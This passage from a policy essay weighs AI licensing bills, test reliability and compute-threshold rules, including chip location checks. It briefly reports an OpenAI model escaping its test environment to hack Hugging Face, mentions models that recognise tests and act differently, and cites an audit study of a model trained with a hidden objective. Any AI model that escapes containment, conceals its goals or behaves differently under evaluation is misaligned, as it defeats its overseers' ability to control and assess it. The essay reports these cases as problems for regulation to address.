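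The report took no position on any bill, but it had more effect on legislation than most academic work. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 early in 2025 with whistleblower protections and a plan for public computing. In July, after the final report, he amended it to require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, citing the group's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill in September. Bullock notes that the 2026 federal draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53.

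A few ideas passed from an expert report to a state law and then to a bill in Congress, and people criticised them at each stage. But those who commented on the report saw only principles. They could not judge whether $500 million was the right revenue threshold, because the report did not propose one. The state legislature added such details later, under the usual pressure of lobbying and amendments.

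Companies also write proposals, which can shape debate before any legislator has a draft. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, published a critique of OpenAI's blueprint for federal AI legislation. Criticism is easy to act on at that stage because nobody has yet traded votes for a clause. But OpenAI had no duty to respond to the institute, and a revised blueprint could not bind anyone. A company is also unlikely to drop a provision merely because it favours the company.

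### Beside the Real Utopias procedure

These processes did better than Wright's conferences at getting the texts changed. Obernolte and Trahan rewrote their most disputed clause within seven weeks, which Gastil and Wright never did. Legislators need votes, which gives them a reason to compromise that scholars lack. The critics also included real opponents, unlike those at the sortition workshop.

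However, nobody chose the critics for what they knew. Bullock happened to write a thorough legal analysis of the federal draft's preemption clause, but nobody published a comparable analysis of its computing threshold, at least not in time to change it. Wright's organisers would have looked for someone to cover the threshold. Europe's chairs came closest to this approach with their working groups, but they had to deal with a thousand people, compared with Wright's twenty.

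The American critics also never had to meet. The trade association wanted a single rulebook, and the state legislators wanted to keep their own. Each side could publish its case without saying what it would accept in exchange, so the sponsors had to guess. A meeting might have shown the sponsors before July whether some of the companies would accept a federal floor if the states agreed on one form for incident reports.

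The most serious omission is a published reply to critics, which authors in Wright's series usually gave. Obernolte and Trahan made many changes but explained few of them, so the people who pointed out the weakness in the whistleblower section still don't know whether their argument was rejected or just left off a committee's agenda.

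## What could written critiques find in a licensing proposal?

Critics could find gaps in a licensing bill for its sponsors to close in a redraft, such as a rule that covers a model's release but not its use inside the company that built it. They could also identify where the bill depends on safety tests that nobody has shown to be reliable. They could not settle whether AI is dangerous enough to justify licensing, because well-informed people still disagree about that after weeks of organised argument.

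The MONITOR Act would make a good anchor manuscript. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Wright wanted manuscripts to be radical, and a licensing requirement is about the most radical control on AI short of a ban.

### What the bill would require, and how its rivals differ

Schiff (2026) gave his reasons three months before the bill, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. He argued that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves, with bad results, and was about to repeat the mistake. He thought independent monitors inside AI companies were one of the most promising ideas.

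The bill goes further than monitors. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, describes it as a full licensing regime (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system and could block dangerous models, but independent verification organisations would do the testing. States could keep their own stronger laws.

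A company or a worried citizen would also want to know which models count as advanced, how good the evidence has to be, and how a developer can appeal against a refusal. Hashim and colleagues' comparison does not cover these points. A reviewer should read the proposal's clauses on them first, because they can make a licence strict or almost meaningless.

The SAFE AI Act would put the government's own staff inside AI companies. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline on 19 November and asked for feedback (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed about two weeks later. It would have government evaluators test a model before the company used it internally or released it, and the commerce secretary could block a release. The Center for AI Standards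 and Innovation could also limit how fast a company's models gained new capabilities. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let officials ban fully automated AI research.

The Ban Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently prohibit superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Accounts differ on what companies would then need permission to do. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that they would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reported that they would need a permit even to work on advanced AI. A development permit would be much harder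 to administer, because officials would have to decide before anyone could test what the model could do.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Ban Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies need clearance for | Releasing an advanced model | Using or releasing a frontier model | Deploying advanced AI, or working on it |
| Who decides | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The commerce secretary | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
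| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company | The department decides |
| When it starts | – | Emergency orders almost at once, most duties after 18 months | A pause until the department has written its rules |
| Penalties | – | Civil penalties | Up to 20 years in prison in some cases |

A dash marks a point that Hashim and colleagues do not describe.

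A careful critic would probably find a fault in the definition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of their ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines it partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Models on sale in December 2026 arguably meet that definition. If they do, a bill aimed at a future technology would ban existing products, and the sponsors should say whether they want that.

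### Three years of argument about licences

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. Two months later Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023) published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which became the standard early case for such controls. They gave three reasons why these models are hard to regulate: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to stop people from misusing deployed models, and capable models spread quickly.

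Under the proposal, experts and governments would agree on safety standards, developers would report to a public authority, and the authority would enforce the standards. One enforcement option the contributors considered was requiring a licence to deploy a model, and perhaps also to train one. The standards would start with procedures, such as assessing a model's risks before release, letting outsiders examine it, and watching for new problems afterwards. The contributors acknowledged that regulation could entrench the largest companies. Several of them worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so sceptics could argue that the proposal favoured their employers.

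In June 2023 the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that training would become cheap enough for capable models to spread whatever governments did. They preferred to strengthen the defences of likely targets. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the research group fast.ai, responded directly to Anderljung and colleagues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that nobody can certify a general-purpose model as safe, any more than a computer or a pen, because the harm depends on what people do with it. He expected that regulators who tried would end up controlling development itself, concentrating power in the few companies they approved.

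Kapoor and Narayanan were largely right that capable models would spread, although Anderljung and colleagues had listed the same problem as a reason to act early. Howard's comparison with a pen has held up less well, because a model can do harm without anyone misusing it. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, whose bill would require a way to shut down dangerous models, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment in 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

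For a time legislators moved towards lighter rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes an emerging consensus on having developers write and publish safety plans, with laws or bills to that effect in at least five states. But proposals for mandatory testing continued. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Department of Energy test the most powerful models before they went on sale, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports. The MONITOR Act therefore revives an idea that already has a substantial published record of objections, which its reviewers could draw on.

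### Would a working licence be desirable?

Howard's worry about power applies even to a licence that works as intended. A few companies and the officials who supervise them would control the most capable AI, and everyone else could use only what that group chose to release. A government could also use the licence to reward companies that pleased it, which would be a problem even if it could defend every refusal on safety grounds.

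Supporters of binding rules reply that the companies already make these decisions on everyone's behalf. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other safety and consumer organisations asked that the government, not AI companies, set enforceable standards. When the SAFE outline came out, Maloy made a version of this argument about the burden of proof, saying that companies building the most powerful systems should show they have "done their homework" before the systems are widely used. At present the government has to find a reason to stop them.

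This reply is good on the companies but weaker on the officials. But the government blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 in June without any licensing law. Since officials already have this power, a statute that required reasons, set deadlines and provided for judicial review could make abuse harder. Whether the MONITOR Act would do that depends on its appeal clause, so the worry about political values is partly a question of drafting.

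A critique could also object that licensing takes attention away from making society more resilient. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they expect its effects to depend on how fast people and organisations change. They call resilience the most neglected defence and want institutions reformed to improve it. This might mean repairing software flaws faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA more effectively. Such measures help against all models, including those that American regulators never see.

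Resilience and licensing are compatible, and a licence might give people time to patch their systems, but the two compete for money and expert staff. A response essay would be most useful if it named the defences that the same budget could buy, because "invest in resilience" is too vague on its own.

### Would it keep working?

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence, Gailmard and colleagues (2024) raised the most serious published objection to the viability of licensing. They found that disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing all depend on measures of safety that experts had not agreed on. They also asked which agency would have the skill to enforce such rules and how legislators would stop the rules from spreading to ever more systems. In their view, a regulation can fail because it doesn't address the harm that prompted it or because its goals conflict.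 Such conflicts often stay hidden until somebody writes the details. For instance, testing whether a model can help to make a weapon may require officials to hold information that they must restrict under security rules.

The problem with tests is worse for a licence than for a duty to publish safety plans, because the regulator must grant or refuse the licence, and a company can challenge a poorly supported refusal in court. Tests can show that a model can do something dangerous, but they are much weaker evidence that it can't, since a more skilful tester might have got the model to do it.

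One reply is that regulators can begin with imperfect tests and improve them, as Anderljung and colleagues proposed. American drug law offers some support. From 1938 it required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but it did not require well-controlled studies showing that it worked until 1962. Much of the method for testing drugs developed while the law was in force. The comparison is limited because a pill has the same effect during a trial as afterwards, whereas some AI models can recognise a test and act differently in it.

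An experiment also provides some evidence about what testers need. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth was the only team without access to the model's internal parameters and training data. One model and four teams are weak evidence, but the result suggests that a licensing bill should state what its verifiers may see, because "independent testing" could mean testing with or without that access.

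The main attraction of the SAFE draft is that evaluators who work inside a company can see how it trains a model, but they may also come to see things as the company does. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review from the finance professor David Beim, who found in 2009 that its supervisors were too ready to defer to the banks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants but limits how long each can stay at one site. A redraft of the SAFE Act could easily copy that rule, but the shortage of staff would be harder to fix because AI companies need the same people and pay far more than the civil service.

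The MONITOR Act avoids part of this by using outside organisations, but someone has to choose and pay them. If developers do, a verifier with a reputation for refusing models may struggle to find clients. The regulator could instead assign verifiers and pay them from a fee on developers. The objection seems to be still under debate on Capitol Hill. In the separate Senate talks over a bill with a power to block models, Stan identified who runs the tests as the main dispute.

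#### Models that a company uses before release

A licence that applies at release doesn't cover how a model is used before then. The OpenAI model that reached Hugging Face did so from a test environment. Companies also use new models on their own code and research, where a model may have more access to valuable systems than any customer would give it. A company could therefore obey a release rule and still run an unapproved model internally for months.

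ARI and the other groups asked the Senate for more examination of models before internal and external deployment, and the SAFE draft covers both. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as requiring approval before release, so critics should check whether another clause restricts internal use. If none does, this is probably the most important gap they could report, and one of the easier ones to fix.

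#### Capture by large companies

Licences can protect the companies that already hold them. If a review costs $5 million, say, a firm that spends billions on training can easily pay, but a young competitor might have to give up. Large companies can also supply the only people who understand the technology, and offer jobs to officials thinking of leaving government.

OpenAI's support for licensing in 2023 made it plausible that AI companies wanted licences as a barrier to rivals, but events in 2026 fit this suspicion less well. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill to lawmakers, and the draft leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which does not itself require licences for models, and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is under existing law. A company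 that wanted licences as a barrier to rivals would be unlikely to propose so weak a bill. The leak does show a company influencing legislation more directly, by writing the first draft itself.

Exempting small developers would reduce the burden on newcomers, but it would also exempt a small developer with a dangerous model. The sponsors can choose the size threshold, but they need data on what reviews cost to know how many competitors a given threshold would drive out.

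#### Open-weight models from abroad

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download and run it, and no authority can recall the copies. A power to approve an American open-weight model before release is therefore much more useful than a power to withdraw it later. The MONITOR Act's regulator could perhaps stop American companies from hosting a foreign open-weight model, but could do little about someone who downloads it elsewhere.

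The best open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. In October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, where a refusal might matter most.

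So if the regulator refused to license an American model because it was too good at breaking into computers, attackers might have something similar in about half a year. Critics of licensing can fairly say that this is a short delay for such a burdensome law. Supporters can answer that half a year is long enough to repair many of the flaws the model would have exploited, provided that software maintainers can use the model first. A bill that only forbids the release would waste that time. A critic with experience in software security would probably suggest a clause giving trusted defenders early access, which would improve the bill substantially.

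Raschka measured the gap from models already on the market, so a licence that held American models back would make the gap look smaller even if foreign developers made no progress. The delay might also slow foreign developers if they learn from American products, but nobody has measured by how much.

These figures make the SAFE draft's starting date look worse. Most of the draft's duties would begin after 18 months, six times Raschka's gap. By then, foreign open-weight models would very probably have overtaken the American models that prompted the bill. Hashim and colleagues regard the delay as the draft's biggest problem. Companies could start reporting incidents or giving evaluators access much sooner, even though a new office needs time to hire people and write standards.

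### Could Congress pass it?

The MONITOR Act is unlikely to pass soon. Schiff introduced it a month before the Congress ends, and of the main frontier bills, only the SAFE draft has a Republican sponsor. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, but they would need Republican votes to override a presidential veto, and Cappelletti reports that President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

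Hashim and colleagues point out, however, that the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Officials are already deciding which AI models people may use, and a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Requiring approval for AI models is therefore hardly unthinkable in Washington. Companies that dislike licences may dislike unpredictable orders even more, and some might accept a written procedure with a deadline and judicial review. The Senate negotiators seem to have reasoned similarly, since their draft would let a company challenge a refusal in federal court.

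Wright saw a link between viability and achievability, and a better appeal clause could affect both. It would make wrongful refusals rarer, and it might also win over a few senators who think licensing gives officials unchecked power. But it could lose votes among people who fear that judges will allow the release of dangerous models. A response essay can identify this tradeoff, but the sponsors would have to find out from their colleagues whether the clause would gain or lose votes overall.

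### Which objections can a redraft meet?

Sponsors who receive 15 response essays need a way to decide what to do with them. The table sorts the main objections to licensing by what it would take to answer each.

| Objection | What would answer it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Companies can use unapproved models internally | A redraft | Cover internal use, except for safety tests |
| Developers will pick lenient verifiers | A redraft | Let the regulator assign verifiers and pay them from a fee |
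| The regulator may never decide | A redraft | Set a deadline and say what follows if the regulator misses it |
| A refusal buys time that nobody uses | A redraft | Give software maintainers and other defenders early access |
| No agreed test shows that a model is safe | A trial | Have separate teams test the same models and compare their verdicts |
| The government cannot hire enough experts | Data | Count the vacancies and the staff hours that one review takes |
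| Licences will drive out small competitors | Data | Record what reviews cost developers of different sizes |
| Foreign open-weight models will soon catch up | Data | Measure the gap for each dangerous ability separately |
| Licensing gives officials and a few companies too much power | A judgement about values | Safeguards can reduce the worry but not remove it |
| Catastrophe is too unlikely to justify the delay | A judgement about likelihood | Legislators have to decide under disagreement |

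An agency could run the trial before any law passed, as a six-month shadow licensing scheme. Two teams would separately test each new model and record whether they would have approved it, but they would have no power to stop its release. If the teams often disagreed, the bill would not be ready, because a company's licence would depend on which team it got. The agency could also slip in models that researchers had trained to hide a dangerous ability and count how many the teams caught, much as Schroter and colleagues planted errors in papers for medical reviewers. The audits that the SI Force has demanded might supply some of this information, if the auditors publish enough to compare.

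Such a trial would still not answer the question in the last row of the table, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 10 out of 200 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90 percent of the dangerous models but wrongly fails 10 percent of the safe ones. The regulator would refuse 28 models, 9 dangerous and 19 safe. About two in three refusals would be mistakes, and one dangerous model would still get through. Any fairly good test for a rare danger has the same problem.

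Whether stopping 9 dangerous models justifies 19 mistakes depends on how much harm those 9 would have done. Even if both groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment agreed on every figure in the trial, the worried participants would probably accept the mistakes gladly, whereas the sceptics might see a regulator that is usually wrong.

Sponsors could abuse this sorting by classifying every inconvenient essay as a disagreement about values. A critic who thinks AI catastrophe is science fiction may also be the first to notice that the bill sets no deadline, which is a fault whatever the critic's motives. It is better to sort objections than critics, because one essay is likely to contain several kinds of objection.

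### One clause before and after

The following clause is an illustration, not the wording of the MONITOR Act. A first draft might read:

> A developer may not release an advanced model until the regulator has approved it.

One critic points out that the developer could go on using the model internally, and proposes adding the words "or use". A second critic, reading that essay before the meeting, notices that this would make approval impossible, because nobody can test a model without using it. A lawyer who represents developers adds that the regulator could refuse a model simply by never answering. A redraft could meet all three points:

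> A developer may not release an advanced model, or use it for anything except safety testing under the regulator's rules, until the regulator has approved it. The regulator must decide within 60 days of receiving a complete application. If the regulator misses the deadline, the developer may ask a federal court to order a decision within 14 days. The model remains unapproved in the meantime.

The last sentence reflects a choice about which mistake is worse. Under the 1938 drug law, a company could sell a new drug if officials did not object within a set period, normally 60 days. In 1960 the maker of thalidomide applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the official in charge, found the evidence inadequate and repeatedly asked for more, which restarted the period each time. The drug was still under review when doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress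 reversed the rule, so a company could no longer sell a new drug just because officials had not objected.

The redraft follows the later rule, but the word "complete" would still let the regulator do what Kelsey did. A developer's lawyer would want a limit on how many times officials can ask for more information, while a critic worried about catastrophe would cite thalidomide to argue against any limit.

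## What could written critiques find in a compute-governance proposal?

Critics of a compute-governance proposal could find badly drawn definitions, perverse incentives and affected parties the drafters overlooked. But critics could not determine by argument alone whether a chip-tracking system would resist a determined smuggler, or how many chips smugglers had already moved. Compute rules depend on hardware more than a licensing bill does, so more of the important questions about them need engineering tests or enforcement data.

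### Why regulate chips?

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the first full case for governing AI through its hardware. They argued that computing power has four useful properties:

- Officials can detect it, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of electricity.
- Its owner can exclude other people from using it, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm once somebody publishes it.
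- It is easy to quantify, since officials can count chips and look up how fast each one works.
- Very few firms make it. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML could supply, and Nvidia designed over 90 percent of the AI chips in data centres.

A government could therefore see who was training large models, direct computing power towards uses it favoured, and withhold it from anyone who broke the rules.

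Later researchers have mostly accepted these properties and studied what is technically feasible. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms by how ready they were for use. Governments can already inspect data centres and control exports. Chips that securely count their own operations would take leading firms 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to become common enough to matter. Ansari concluded that the mechanisms an international treaty would need most are the least ready.

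Ansari also found that the European, American and British approaches had all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, with no independent way to check them. Chips are easy to count, but it is much harder to establish how someone used them in the past.

### How much computing does a model take?

Guidelines that the European Commission (2025) wrote for AI developers include a standard estimate for large language models:

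C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of computing operations in training. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that the model trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer does about two, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

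Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If chips run at half their peak speed, as the Commission assumes, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about 12 weeks. Large training runs are detectable in the sense that hiding 10,000 chips for 12 weeks would be difficult.

Under the EU's AI Act, this model would be presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer would owe extra duties. The presumption starts at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a figure still in force in the version of 27 July 2026, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. California's SB 53 starts at 10<sup>26</sup>, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The model's compute is 3.6 times the European threshold but only about a third of the Californian one.

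The formula applies to "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. If our example used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, training would take about 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and the model would fall below both thresholds. A bill that based its limit on the number of parameters would treat both versions the same, even though training the dense one would take ten times as much computing.

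The Commission's examples show that parameter count can be a poor guide to training compute. It estimated that one model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations to train, while another with 600 million took 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup>, because its developer trained it on far more text.

These examples helped the Commission decide which models count as general-purpose, a much lower bar than the one for systemic risk. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the Commission's consultation paper with its final guidelines, records that the suggested threshold rose from 10<sup>22</sup> operations to 10<sup>23</sup>. The change came after a public consultation, so it is at least possible for outsiders to correct a compute definition before it takes effect.

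### Should a threshold go up or down?

The dispute over compute thresholds was already well developed in 2024. Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk was too uncertain, and changing too fast, for a fixed number to work. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, because they did not think compute alone should decide a developer's duties. A law could satisfy both sides on that point if crossing the threshold led to an evaluation before any heavier duties.

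Hooker's worry about change has become easier to quantify. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to produce today. At the slower rate, 10<sup>25</sup> would be enough in about two years, and at the faster rate, in less than seven months. California's Department of Technology must review its definitions by 1 January 2027 and then every year, which might be often enough in the first case but not in the second. A critic can point this out without knowing which estimate is right.

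Sastry and colleagues replied to the efficiency objection before most of these estimates existed. They argued that the computing needed for any particular ability falls, but the computing used to train the best models keeps rising because developers use the savings to train better models. A threshold can therefore keep identifying the leading developers as long as larger training runs are worthwhile.

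This reply works for a law about the leading developers, but it doesn't address a laggard who reaches last year's dangerous ability with a tenth of the computing power. If efficiency keeps improving, a single consumer chip might eventually be enough. *The Closing Window* concludes that governing AI through compute would then probably become infeasible.

France and Germany, by contrast, wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio also backed revising the threshold and giving companies a way to rebut the presumption.

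The Commission planned to review the threshold in 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April it still had not committed to changing it, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold within months.

Critics who think the compute threshold is too low and critics who think it will soon be too high can both be right, because the right threshold depends on the law's purpose. If the law is meant to cover only the most advanced developers, the threshold should rise as they use more compute. But if it is meant to stop careless developers from building models that could help someone make biological weapons, the threshold should fall as such models take less compute to build.

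California chose the first aim, requiring its yearly review to keep the definition on models "at the frontier". The legislature acknowledges in its findings that models behind the frontier may later need another law. The FRONTIER Act fits the same aim without stating it, because it lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it. A response essay could ask the sponsors of any threshold which aim they have, and check whether their procedure for updating the number serves it.

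Advocates of an international treaty disagree even more widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give numbers. Their thresholds for banning training range from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Two of the four would prohibit our 400-billion-parameter model, and the other two would allow it under a licence or monitoring. The proposals' supporters would argue more productively about a worked example like this than about whether to have thresholds at all.

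### What the count leaves out

Developers can make a small model much better by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a larger one. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (February 2025) identified distillation as one of the techniques undermining the European threshold. Five months later, the Commission's guidelines allowed developers to leave out the computing used to train the larger model. A company could therefore use 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a large model, use 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> to train a small one on its outputs, and count only the 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> for the small model.

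There is a reasonable case for this exemption, since a start-up that rents a large model may not know how much computing went into it. But that reason does not apply to a company that trained both models and knows the figure. A critic could propose limiting the exemption to models that somebody else trained.

The guidelines count the operations a developer spends using a model to write private training data toward the developer's total, including operations spent on samples it threw away. They don't count these operations if the data are public. A developer just over the threshold could therefore lower its total by publishing the data. Few companies would probably do this, because it would also give the data to competitors, but the drafters should at least know that they have created the incentive.

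*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, said the count was impossible because developers cannot isolate the computing used to generate only the artificial data that end up in a training set. It also called for a higher threshold.

The final guidelines kept the requirement but accept estimates within a 30 percent margin of error. Our example would be above the European threshold even if the estimate were 30 percent too high. For a model with an estimate of 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>, however, the true figure could be above or below the threshold.

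SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and later fine-tuning, but doesn't mention synthetic data. A company that operates in both places may therefore need two compute totals for the same model. Regulators could avoid this duplication by agreeing on one definition.

A developer can also use computing to improve a model's answers after training, by letting it reason for longer or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the threshold regimes it reviewed attaches any duty to this computing. It suggests that a system might need only 10<sup>24</sup> training operations to match an ability that would otherwise take 10<sup>26</sup>, if it uses enough extra computing on each answer.

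Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, because the parameters aren't being adjusted. Giving our example model a million tokens to work on one problem would take about 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations. Its owner could do this 45 million times before using as much computing as training did. Any one user could get the benefit with far too little computing for a regulator to notice, so a second threshold for running models would be hard to enforce. It would probably be better to require safety tests to give the model as much time to reason as a determined user could afford.

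Article 51 of the EU's AI Act partly addresses all of these gaps by letting the Commission classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. This makes the threshold more like Heim and Koessler's filter. But officials can use this power only if they find out about the model, and a developer below the threshold has less reason to tell them.

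Specialised models are harder to govern through compute. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a lower reporting threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained mainly on biological data, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Sastry and colleagues accepted that compute governance cannot reliably reach such models and that governments need other policies for them.

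### Can anyone check where a chip is?

Export controls forbid sales to certain buyers, but a chip can change hands after the sale. One remedy is for the chip to help prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a coded challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Timing replies to several servers narrows down the location.

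Ansari rates a software version of this as near-term, meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Nvidia's H100 already has secure hardware that could support it. Brass and Aarne, whose study Ansari cites, estimated that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years, which is very little compared with the price of the chips.

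The larger risks are to privacy and security. Sastry and colleagues warned that reports on computing could expose trade secrets, show rivals how much a model cost to build, or create a store of information that attracts spies. Operators of military data centres would have particular reason to object. A location check can avoid some of these risks because it needs to reveal only the country a chip is in, not what it is computing. A law can also exclude the chips in ordinary computers and phones.

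Some proposals go further and would disable a chip whose location nobody can verify. This would make diverted chips less valuable, but it would also give hackers a new target. If the location check wrongly failed one chip in a thousand each month, the owner of 100,000 chips would lose 100 a month until somebody fixed the error. Foreign governments may object even to a system that never fails, because another country could use it to switch off their data centres. Ansari considers this political objection more serious than the technical ones.

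A panel of critics could raise all of these points, but it would need at least one member who knows how to build chips. Ansari complains that policy researchers, lawyers and political scientists wrote nearly all the literature on hardware controls and rarely asked whether the devices they proposed could be built.

### The AI Diffusion rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the AI Diffusion rule. It expanded export controls on advanced chips and model weights (the trained parameters of an AI model) and set security requirements for storing chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

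The rule divided the world into three tiers. According to Mondaq's *Reversal of certain artificial intelligence export control rules*, it placed few restrictions on close allies in the first tier, moderate restrictions on the second and significant restrictions on the third.

It was an interim final rule, which an agency can issue before it has considered comments. The Bureau could legally do this because US law exempts most export controls from notice and comment. It invited comments until 15 May, the day most of the new requirements were due to start. On 13 May, under President Trump, it announced it was dropping the rule.

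The first tier included 10 of the EU's 27 members, among them France and Germany, but left out the rest, including Poland. Two European commissioners objected the day the rule was announced. The division offended the excluded countries and was awkward to enforce, because goods move freely within the EU's single market. Anyone with the list of countries and some knowledge of Europe could have noticed this in 2024. Officials could then have treated the EU as one destination, or at least explained why they would not.

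The Semiconductor Industry Association complained on the first day that officials had rushed out the rule without meaningful input from industry. The timing supports this complaint, though companies often make it about rules they dislike. The second-tier countries had even less say, although the rule would have determined how many advanced chips they could buy.

Critics also argued that limits on American chips would push these countries towards Chinese suppliers. A response essay can describe this sort of perverse incentive well. Eleven months before the rule, Sastry and colleagues had warned that denying chips to China would strengthen its reasons to build a separate supply chain. The Bureau could have asked critics to apply the same reasoning to the second tier. The critics could not have measured how many buyers would switch, and nobody else could measure it either, because the rule never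 took full effect.

The change of government better explains the decision to drop the whole rule. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes a significant shift from broad licensing to narrower, risk-based controls. The new officials scrapped the tiers because they disagreed with the approach. They also repeated some of the critics' complaints, saying that the rule was too burdensome and would damage relations with second-tier countries, but they could have met those complaints by moving countries between tiers or simplifying the paperwork.

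Written critiques in autumn 2024 would therefore probably have improved the rule but not stopped the incoming administration from dropping it. They might have done more if the critics had included people close to that administration, who could have said which parts it would keep.

Some of the Diffusion rule's purpose survived. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The rule had put all five countries in its second tier. The administration had rejected broad licensing eighteen months earlier, but it returned to a smaller version after evidence that chips were reaching China through other countries.

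### What the diverted chips add

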